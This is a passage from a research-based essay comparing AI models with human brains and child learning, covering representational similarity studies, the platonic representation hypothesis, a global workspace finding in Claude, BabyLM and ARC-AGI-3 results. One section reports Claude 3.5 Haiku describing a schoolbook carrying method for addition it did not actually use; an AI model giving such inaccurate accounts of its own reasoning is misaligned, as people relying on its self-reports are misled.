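A network and a brain could independently arrive at similar solutions because both have to deal with the same world. Researchers look for these similarities in internal representations, the patterns of activity that encode a thing or an idea. When someone sees a banana, some nerve cells fire more and others less. When a network processes a picture of a banana, each of its units takes a particular value. Researchers can't compare the two patterns number by number, because a brain scan might give a few hundred numbers and a network several thousand, and no number from the scan corresponds to a particular number from the network.

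### Comparing tables of similarities

Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by checking whether things that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in the network. Suppose researchers show someone an apple, a banana and a red ball, and record the pattern of brain activity for each. They calculate how similar the patterns are for each pair of objects, then do the same for the network. The results might look like this table, which uses invented numbers from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

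| Pair | Similarity in the brain | Similarity in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and banana | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Apple and red ball | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Banana and red ball | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns. Each column has an average of 0.5. The brain's scores differ from that average by +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, and the network's by +0.1, +0.2 and −0.3. Multiplying these differences row by row and adding the results gives 0.03 − 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.07. The squared differences add up to 0.14 in each column, so the correlation is 0.07 ÷ 0.14 = 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The match is only partial because the two fruits are the most similar pair in the brain, while the two round red things are the most similar pair in the network. In both, the banana and the ball are the least similar pair.

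If the network's score for every pair were 0.1 higher than the brain's, the correlation between the two sets of scores would still be 1, because it depends only on how the scores vary from pair to pair. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but 100 objects give 4,950 pairs.

### Predicting brain activity from network activity

The other common method uses the network to predict brain recordings. People read sentences in a scanner, which measures activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers give the network the same sentences and record the activity of its units. For each voxel, they find the weighted sum of unit activities that best fits the recording. They then use those weights to predict the voxel's response to sentences left out of the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the measured responses.

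A high score means that the network's activity contains information that varies with brain activity. The network may still organize this information differently from the brain, because the fitting can use a few units and ignore thousands of others. The information may also have little to do with thinking. For example, a clock on an office wall would predict some of the workers' brain activity, because people get hungry around noon.

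### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. A photograph and a sentence can be like two shadows of the same event. A network that gets good enough at modelling either photographs or sentences should end up representing the events behind them.

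"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to converge on the same representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose networks have fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Training tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

Huh and colleagues also show mathematically how two networks could end up with the same table of similarities. Some networks learn which things tend to occur together. For these, the similarity of two things approaches the following quantity, apart from a constant:

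log (how often they occur together ÷ how often they would by chance)

If cups and saucers each appear in 10 percent of scenes, they would appear together by chance in 1 percent. If they actually appear together in 5 percent, the ratio of actual to chance is 5. A network trained on photographs of these scenes and one trained on written descriptions would both learn the logarithm of this ratio, log 5, as long as every photograph and description captured the whole scene. In a real example, how often colours occur together in images and how often colour words occur together in text both give roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

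Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from larger comparisons. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. To compare vision with language, the researchers used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar, and the ten captions that a language model treated as most similar to that picture's caption. They then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or between one and two matches out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong similarity or major differences.

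*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) infers from the hypothesis that, if brains also represent this shared reality, then larger models, models trained on more varied data, and models that handle both pictures and text should all match brains more closely. Kurzweil would then get machines with humanlike representations even if nobody ever reverse engineered the brain.

### Tests of the hypothesis

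Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider layers raise the scores because they produce more accidental correlations. Deeper networks raise them because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, and more comparisons make a high score by chance more likely.

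Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data so that each picture had the wrong caption, then measuring how high the scores were. After the correction, the trend towards a shared overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which things were near neighbours, but not in how far apart things were.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this agreement is coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle because nothing is closer. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million, the match between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

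*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that this fall is at least partly an effect of scale. The ten nearest neighbours out of millions are much closer than the ten nearest out of a thousand, so the test becomes stricter as the collection grows. That is true, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same stricter test. Pictures and text therefore do seem to produce representations that differ in their fine detail. Longer captions improved the match only up to a length somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

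Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models did not continue the trend towards matching vision models more closely. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace much of this to poor captions. They compared 21 language models with a vision model on photographs that people had described carefully. The language models' scores on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.66 with how closely they matched the vision model, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. The trend held when the researchers cut the careful descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length did not fully explain it. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with the match. Knowledge of the world seems to bring language and vision models closer together, but skill at mathematics may not.

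Networks that are similar after training may also have been similar before it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 for similarity to each other, while trained ones scored only 0.612. Network width can inflate this kind of measure, so the exact figures may mislead. Still, they suggest that some of the similarity between language models comes from their shared design, which brains do not have.

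*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem. Suppose a unit responds to horses and also to cows seen on a dark night. It might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark". Two networks could have the same table of similarities whichever it represents, so the table can't show what they represent.

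These results are also hard to use as evidence about minds in general, because people took the photographs, chose what to put in them and wrote the captions. A vision model and a language model may form similar representations partly because both were trained on what people find worth recording. Huh and colleagues note that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce convergence on humanlike representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also limit their argument to systems that do many tasks well, since a system built for one purpose may do better with a shortcut.

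### Language models and the brain's language areas

Comparisons with brain recordings test more directly whether networks resemble human brains. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues used 43 models to predict activity in people's language areas. The best was OpenAI's GPT2-XL, released in 2019. On one set of recordings, it predicted the activity as well as any model could be expected to, given the noise in the measurements. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity. The researchers took this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language.

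Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same three sets of recordings and found much simpler explanations. In one set, people had read short passages a sentence at a time. Schrimpf and colleagues had fitted their predictions on some sentences and tested them on others from the same passages. But brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made close together are similar whatever the person is reading. Hadidi and colleagues wrote a program that used only information about which sentences, words or moments of a story came close together. On all three sets, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better.

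When the researchers tested the predictions on whole passages they had left out, their program scored zero. GPT2-XL also did worse but still scored above zero. They then predicted brain activity from people's position in the text and how fast the words came. For one set of recordings, they added a fixed code for each word, regardless of context. In every set, these simple features accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in brain activity that GPT2-XL had explained. Among models that use context, those better at predicting the next word were no longer reliably better at predicting brain activity.

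An untrained GPT2-XL had also predicted brain activity surprisingly well, which some researchers took to mean that the transformer design is itself brainlike. Position and word rate explained more than 98 percent of that result. Two of the authors, Feghhi and Hadidi, had already reached a similar conclusion in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), which traced an untrained model's predictions to the length and position of sentences.

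This is a serious problem for the 2021 study, but less so for the field. The three sets of recordings came from only ten, five and five people. Of 28 studies on other recordings, Hadidi and colleagues found only one that had mixed its test data in the same way. Position may also reflect a real process, because a reader's understanding builds up over a sentence.

Other evidence suggests that some of the likeness matters for language. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that the match with the brain is specific to models that learned from human language, although it found that information about word position was also essential. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tested the importance of the match more directly, by altering language models to remove their match with brain recordings while trying to preserve their ability to predict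 text. The altered models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that kept the match.

*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for brain activity that language models fail to predict when people follow stories. The gaps that stood out involved social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Training GPT2-XL further on these subjects improved its match with the brain. Kapor thought a machine without a body or feelings would lack this knowledge, so he would have expected both gaps, but not that more text would reduce them.

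### Object concepts in language models and vision models

Researchers can also compare which objects people and machines treat as similar. In the odd-one-out task, someone sees three objects and picks the one that fits least well with the others. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Choosing the flamingo suggests that the person sorts objects partly by whether people made them. A standard list of 1,854 objects has about a billion possible triplets, so researchers collect choices for a sample of them and work out a small set of dimensions that would explain those choices.

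Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gathered 4.7 million such judgements from models, some of which process pictures as well as text. From these they extracted 66 dimensions, many of which people could interpret. According to Xinhua (2025), the dimensions correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories of object. Models that process pictures made choices more like people's than text-only models did.

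This shows that a machine can learn to sort objects much as people do. It is weaker evidence of how the machine works internally, because the researchers inferred the 66 dimensions from its answers. Someone who had only read that flamingos are birds could give the usual answer about the suit and the car.

Networks that recognize images sort objects differently from people. Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the dimensions behind people's judgements with those inside such networks. People relied mainly on meaning, such as whether something is an animal or a tool. The networks relied mainly on appearance, as a network might if it grouped an apple with a red ball. Some of the networks' dimensions looked humanlike but were less consistent than people's.

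The two results are compatible if much of what makes concepts humanlike comes from language. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) supports this, as it found that concepts in models trained only on text predicted people's judgements and brain activity. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* cites evidence that a language model's representation of a caption matches brain activity in someone looking at the picture without the caption.

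### Better vision models that match primates less well

In the early years of modern neural networks, vision models that were better at recognizing objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area that monkeys and people use to recognize objects. Many neuroscientists hoped that progress in AI would keep producing better models of the brain. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows that the trend has since reversed, and models that are better at recognizing objects are now worse at predicting these neurons.

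On a standard set of recordings from monkeys, vision models got better at predicting neurons' responses as they got better at naming objects, until they could name the objects in about 70 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. At that point they explained about half of the variation in the responses, and more accurate models explained less. In a second set of recordings, EVA-02, a 2023 model with better-than-human accuracy, predicted neurons' responses only about as well as a small model from 2019.

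The researchers also compared which parts of a picture people and networks use. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the parts that helped them recognize an object. The researchers then calculated which pixels most affected each network's decision. The most humanlike network accounted for about half of the variation in people's choices, and more accurate networks matched people much less closely. Some networks relied on the background or on watermarks. Watermarks can help a network identify a product when many photographs of it come from the same agency, but monkeys don't recognize fruit this way.

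A network can be more accurate without being less humanlike. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, the networks also became better at predicting how monkeys' neurons respond. So machines can see in a humanlike way, but ordinary training for accuracy no longer brings them closer to it.

These findings are consistent with the evidence that capable vision models become more similar to each other. Different networks can learn the same shortcuts because they are trained on similar images with similar objectives. Convergence among models therefore doesn't by itself show that they are becoming more like people.

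### The same answer by a different procedure

Even when a network and a brain have similar patterns of activity, they may use those patterns differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One process estimates that the total is in the low to middle nineties, while a parallel process works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The model answers 95, the only number that fits both.

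When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had learned to explain addition from people's writing, separately from learning to add through its own training. People sometimes misdescribe their own thinking too, but someone who adds on paper and says they carried the 1 is usually right.

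In Marr's terms, the model and the child compute the same thing with different algorithms. It would be a mistake to take the model's explanation as evidence that the two share a procedure, as it was with Centaur's imitation of human memory limits.

Timing can mislead in a similar way. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Andrea de Varda and colleagues found, across seven tasks, that the amount a model wrote predicted how long people took on the same problems. They concluded that the models match human reasoning in effort as well as in answers. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that the correlation doesn't show that the two have a common cause. Multiplying two six-digit numbers takes longer than multiplying two single digits by almost any method, so a person and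 a machine could both slow down without reasoning alike.

### A possible global workspace in Claude

The best evidence so far for a humanlike organization inside a language model concerns which of its internal representations it can report. According to global workspace theory, an influential account of conscious access, the brain has many specialized processes that work separately and mostly without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all of these processes can read it. For example, someone planning dinner can say what they intend to cook, but not how their eyes found the recipe on the page.

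Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude. They began with representations that the model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activity would affect what the model writes, now or later, and averaged this over a thousand texts to separate a general readiness to write a word from the effect of one context. The resulting method, called the Jacobian lens, turns the activity at any point into a list of words the model is disposed to write.

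The words the lens shows are often absent from both the question and the answer. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". While it wrote the numbers, the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". When the model read computer code with a mistake, the lens showed that the model had detected it.

Gurnee and colleagues tested for five properties that researchers associate with conscious access in people:

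- The model can report the information.
- It can bring a concept to mind or hold it there when asked.
- It uses the information for reasoning in steps.
- It can use the same information for many different tasks.
- Most of its other processing takes place without this information.

The researchers found evidence of all five properties. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The ability to report the information is the least surprising property, because the researchers chose the representations for it. The others didn't have to follow, since a word could be ready for the model to say without playing any part in its reasoning.

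Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a workspace might develop without anyone designing it because putting intermediate results in a common format lets many processes use what one process writes. This would be useful to both brains and networks, so the same problem may have led to the same kind of solution in both.

Claude's workspace resembles the brain's mostly in what it does. In the brain, signals travel back and forth in loops, while in Claude they pass through the layers once for each token. Claude also has no clearly separate specialized processors. The researchers don't know whether concepts compete for entry to its workspace as sharply as they seem to in people. The lens is incomplete because its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

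According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the company invited outside experts to comment, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had developed the neuronal version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the report's authors, and that the report changed partly in response. Their involvement makes it more likely that the tests address the theory as its creators understand it, but it isn't an independent replication.

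The blog post *J-Space* repeats a small example of the method on a model that anyone can download. It concludes that the finding does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues also take no position on this, since having information available for reasoning and speech may not be the same as feeling anything.

### Whether greater capability brings greater likeness

The answer differs by domain. For the meanings of words and objects, models have generally become more humanlike as they have become more capable. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* had people and models rate how similar pairs of things are, then compared the two sets of ratings. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people's ratings more closely than smaller models did. But several recent models with 8 to 14 billion weights did better than the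 much larger GPT-3.5, so size was not the only factor. The models also had trouble reproducing differences between individuals, so they may resemble an average person more than any particular one.

The evidence is mixed but leans towards better language models being more similar to the brain in how they process language. Hadidi and colleagues note that studies with more data and longer stories often find that better models predict brain activity more accurately. However, one study found that as training continues, a model can keep improving at predicting words after it has stopped improving at predicting brain activity.

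As vision models became more capable, they first became more similar to the brain and then less similar. A model can do arithmetic correctly by an unfamiliar method, but one example isn't enough to tell whether more capable models generally reason more or less like people. The workspace finding doesn't establish a trend either, because that would require similar tests on models of different capability.

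The difference between language and vision probably has a lot to do with what training rewards. A model has to track distinctions that matter to people in order to predict what they write, but it can label a photograph correctly using anything in the picture that helps, such as a watermark.

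## Whether machines learn as children do

Two minds can learn similar concepts in different ways. Language models sort words and objects much as people do, but they learn from far more text than anyone could read. They would resemble us more closely if they also learned words in the same order as children, or needed no more language than a child gets.

### How much language a child hears

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimates that children hear at most about a million words a month, and that some hear about a tenth of that. A young person who reads two or three books a week adds roughly ten million words a year.

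OpenAI trained its 2020 model, GPT-3, on 500 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about a trillion. Many companies keep their figures secret, but Frank cites a leak that put one company's model at 3.6 trillion. The table divides the leaked figure by the number of words a person hears. The row for age 15 applies Frank's monthly rates, and the other estimates are his own.

| Age | Words, low estimate | Words, high estimate | Model's tokens for each of the person's words |
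|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 million | 60 million | 60,000 to 600,000 |
| 15 | 18 million | 180 million | 20,000 to 200,000 |
| 20 | 30 million | 200 million | 18,000 to 120,000 |
| 20, keen reader | | 400 million | 9,000 |

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) puts an adolescent's input at about 100 million words, which would make the ratio 36,000. Some tokens are only parts of words, so counting words instead would lower all these ratios by perhaps a quarter. Newer models may have widened the gap. In a 2025 talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank put the gap at three to four orders of magnitude at least, and sometimes as many as six, a factor of a million.

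According to *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At ten million words a year, that is about 920 billion words.

These ratios make language models look worse at learning language than they are, because the models also learn much that a five-year-old doesn't know from the same text, including chemistry, contract law and dozens of languages. But Frank points out that even a child who hears very little language can learn a new board game at school. In 2023, models trained on about as much text as a person encounters continued text incoherently and could not learn a new task from a description of it.

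### What children have besides words

Frank suggests three explanations for children's efficiency. The first is evolution, which may have given infants some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or a brain that acquires such knowledge quickly. Evolution could not have given them anything like a language model's training text, because the genome is too small. At about four bytes per token, a training text of 3.6 trillion tokens takes up some 14 trillion bytes, roughly 18,000 times what the human genome holds by Kurzweil's figures. Evolution is therefore more likely to have supplied a good way of learning than a large stock of facts.

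Frank's second explanation is that children see, hear, touch, taste and smell the things people talk about. A child who hears "cup" while holding one has much less to infer than a network trained only on text. Still, blind children learn to talk and deaf children learn to sign, so neither sight nor hearing is essential to learning a language.

The third is that children take part in conversations. A girl who points at a heron and says "duck" may hear at once that it is a heron, so she gets the word when she needs it. Adults also simplify what they say to her. In pretraining, a network can't ask questions, and its mistakes don't affect which text it gets next. Later training on people's feedback is a little more like a child's experience, and Frank thinks it probably explains why ChatGPT responds so well in conversation.

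*The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* describes critics who stress much the same differences and add that children may have an innate tendency to look for phrases nested inside other phrases. Almost every child has all of these advantages, so researchers can't easily tell how much each one contributes, but they can give a machine some and withhold others.

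### The order in which models learn words and grammar

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) compared when children and several kinds of neural network, including GPT-2, learned more than 600 words. The words came from a standard checklist on which parents mark the words their child understands or says. They measured how well each network predicted each word at successive points in training, and used the resulting curve to give the word an "age of acquisition".

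Both children and networks were slower to learn words that tend to occur in longer utterances. But how often a word occurs had a far greater effect on the networks. Early in training, they predicted words largely by how common they were, whatever the context. They then began to take the preceding word into account, and only later made more subtle predictions. A network that starts this way will learn "the" very early, whereas children usually say "ball" and "dog" before "the", even though they hear "the" constantly.

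A word's concreteness, length and part of speech also had markedly different effects on children and networks. Chang and Bergen think this shows the importance of social interaction and sensory experience for children. That is plausible, since a ball is easy to point at and fun to ask for, and neither fact helps a network predict text. However, the two "ages" measure different things, because a child counts as having acquired a word by using or understanding it, while a network only has to predict it in the right places.

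Evanson (2023), in *Language acquisition*, tested GPT-2's grammar during training and compared the results with the speech of 54 children between 18 months and 6 years old. Both the network and the children tended to acquire skills in a consistent order, but only some of the network's stages matched the children's. The network also learned its skills in parallel, so even the ones it mastered last had been improving since the first steps of training.

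GPT-2's parallel learning is unsurprising, because a single batch of training text might contain a nursery rhyme and a legal judgment, and the network adjusts its weights to predict both. The order that remains is probably due largely to some patterns being simpler or more common than others. Those patterns would also be easier for children, so a shared order is better evidence about language than about the learner. Children must first sort a stream of sound into the speech sounds of their language and find the words in it, while GPT-2 receives text that people have already divided into words.

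Neural networks can share a learning strategy with children. Someone who hears "She gorped that it was raining" can guess from the sentence's structure that "gorp" means something like "say" or "think". Psychologists call this syntactic bootstrapping. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* reports that language models do it too. The researchers took about 10 million tokens of speech to children and trained models on altered versions, with some words replaced or the word order shuffled. This let them separate the effect of sentence structure from that of the surrounding words.

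### Training on a child's share of language

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests whether language models need trillions of words by inviting researchers to train the best model they can on either 10 million or 100 million. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 percent of the first round's text was plausible as a child's input, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. Transcripts of real speech to children are scarce. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* puts the North American English part of CHILDES, the main public archive, at about 5 million words, or up to a year of one child's input.

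One of the challenge's main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. According to the same study of language input, the best models come close to human competence on grammar after training on about as many words as a child hears. A network therefore seems to need far fewer than trillions of words to learn grammar. The rest of the text probably helps it mostly to learn about the world and to take on new tasks.

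Preferring the right sentence is much easier than holding a conversation. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* notes that even the most impressive early entries failed to produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by the age of two. It also criticizes the challenge for limiting how much text a model could use but not how many times it could go through it. Later rules allow ten passes, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), so a model with 100 million words can process a billion in all. Children may hear a bedtime story that many times, but not everything said to them.

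The winning methods aren't especially childlike either. In 2025, the winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks learned by guessing hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides, whereas children hear sentences from beginning to end. It also changed which words it hid as training went on. The organizers ranked entries separately for how well they did the tasks and how humanlike they were, recognizing that a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which keeps both standard sizes and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

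Frank worries that even the best network might fail on this much text if the text isn't coherent talk about the here and now. A large model can write more suitable text. Small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by a language model, write surprisingly well. But the large model had first learned from an enormous body of text, and its simple, well-formed stories pass on some of what it learned. Parents give a child similar help, though they did not need to learn from trillions of words first.

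### A network that learned from one child's recordings

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on some of what one child saw and heard. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that the child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, paired with transcripts of what people said to him.

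The network had one part for images and another for words. Training moved its representations of a video frame and an utterance closer together if they came from the same moment and further apart if they didn't. A single moment isn't enough to determine what "ball" means, because a room contains many things. But over many moments, balls are in view more often when someone says "ball" than when nobody does.

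The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four frames and asking it to choose the frame that showed what the word named. It was correct about 62 percent of the time across 22 kinds of object and scene, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. So a fairly general learning method can connect some words with things using only a small fraction of one child's experience and no built-in knowledge of objects.

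The test used frames from the same child's recordings, and the network did less well with pictures of objects on plain backgrounds. It also learned from written transcripts, so it never had to find words in speech. The researchers tested it only on words for visible things, not on words such as "want", "gone" and "more", which small children use constantly. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* later applied the approach to recordings from three children, and networks trained on each child's recordings again learned to match words with things.

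These experiments weaken the claim that a learner needs a lot of innate knowledge to learn its first nouns, but they don't show that children learn them the same way. A toddler decides what to look at and pick up, while the network had no control over what the camera recorded.

### Moravec's paradox and core knowledge

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. For example, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 needed a person to move its pieces. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox.

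Moravec's explanation relied on the same evolutionary history that Zador and colleagues later cited in their case for brain-inspired AI. He argued that perception and movement require a great deal of computation but feel effortless to us because they evolved so long ago, while we find abstract reasoning hard because we are not very good at it. If he is right, how hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

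In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in models that process both pictures and text. "Core knowledge" is psychologists' term for basic abilities that people have from early childhood, such as understanding that a toy still exists when a cloth covers it. The researchers tested 230 models on 12 such abilities, using 11 different prompts for each model.

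The models did consistently worse on the basic abilities than on more advanced ones. Larger models were generally better at the advanced tasks, but size helped less with the basic ones and sometimes not at all. Children, by contrast, tend to build advanced abilities on basic ones, learning to keep track of a hidden toy before they can explain where someone else will look for it.

The researchers also altered test items so that a model relying on a superficial cue would give the wrong answer, a method they call Concept Hacking. For example, a model might learn that the answer to questions about hidden toys is usually "it is still there". If the altered picture shows someone taking the toy away, a child who understands hiding will change her answer, but a model that has learned the cue won't. The results suggested that larger models were relying more on such shortcuts rather than coming closer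 to understanding the concepts. The models tested are old by late-2026 standards, so we can't tell from the study whether the best current systems have the same weakness.

### How quickly the ARC-AGI-3 gap closed

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test on which people did far better than the best models of the time. It consists of small games on a coloured grid that rely on core knowledge but require no language or facts about the world. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so they have to try things, work out what matters and plan how to finish each level. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with the number people take, so wasted actions lower it.

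According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize foundation recruited 458 members of the public in San Francisco to play the test's games. It paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The foundation says humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one, not that a typical person completes them all. On the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent.

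When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43 and 0.18 percent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the company's confusion that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it credits with settling a long-standing conjecture in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. This contrast is another example of Moravec's paradox.

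OpenAI attributed the result to memory. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game and carries out its moves. With the official harness, no frontier model got past the first level of one public game, which 8 of 11 people had completed. OpenAI then used a harness that kept Sol's earlier reasoning and compressed it when it grew too long, and Sol completed all six levels.

Since September, scores have come from two kinds of harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is meant for comparing different companies' models under the same conditions, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The table combines scores from ARC Prize with those in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results.

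| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The best score on the Standard harness rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in under six months and to 81.2 percent two months later. With an adapter, a full score means completing every level at least as efficiently as the median person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

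The adapter scores seem the fairer comparison with people, since the players in San Francisco could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. On that basis, the performance gap on these games has closed. By September, it was wrong to conclude from the March scores that language models can't explore or learn the rules of an unfamiliar world.

### What the scores leave open

The harness accounts for much of the improvement. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. But Sol's score only tripled when OpenAI changed the harness, which would have left it at around a quarter of the marks, so Astra must also be a much better player than Sol.

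Astra's method somewhat resembles a careful adult's. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking its state and planning moves. The leading open-source entry in June, from the team Tufa Labs, wrote and ran Python code to solve each game. People may form rules in their heads too, but a three-year-old can work out how a new toy behaves without being able to write a program or describe the toy's mechanics in symbols. A machine might have reached the same result by using its strength at formal reasoning to make up for something that infants have and it lacks.

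Training could also have helped in ways the score doesn't show. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that models had started to overfit earlier versions of the test, as developers collected training data for that kind of puzzle. The foundation keeps its scoring games private so models can't simply memorize them, but a model may still have practised on thousands of similar games.

ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its score counts actions from the first move of a game, so it leaves out what the player learned before that. Astra may need half as many moves as a person to complete a level, but if its training resembled that of other large models, it had already processed thousands of times as many words as the person had heard in a lifetime.

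The games are also much more predictable than the world infants learn about. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the foundation's caution that the games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A baby who drops a spoon sees it bounce differently each time, and an adult may or may not pick it up.

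## Whether resemblance survives when machines learn beyond human examples

Much of language models' resemblance to people probably comes from imitating human writing. Developers also train them by rewarding results, such as a working program or a valid proof, whether or not a person would have reached them the same way. The resemblance could therefore fade as developers do more of this training.

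### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people probably won't make machines superhuman in fields such as mathematics and science. They think developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that is good enough to improve a strong model. Human data also can't include a theorem that nobody has proved yet.

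Some researchers want machines to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated another 100 million, about a thousand for every human proof, by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

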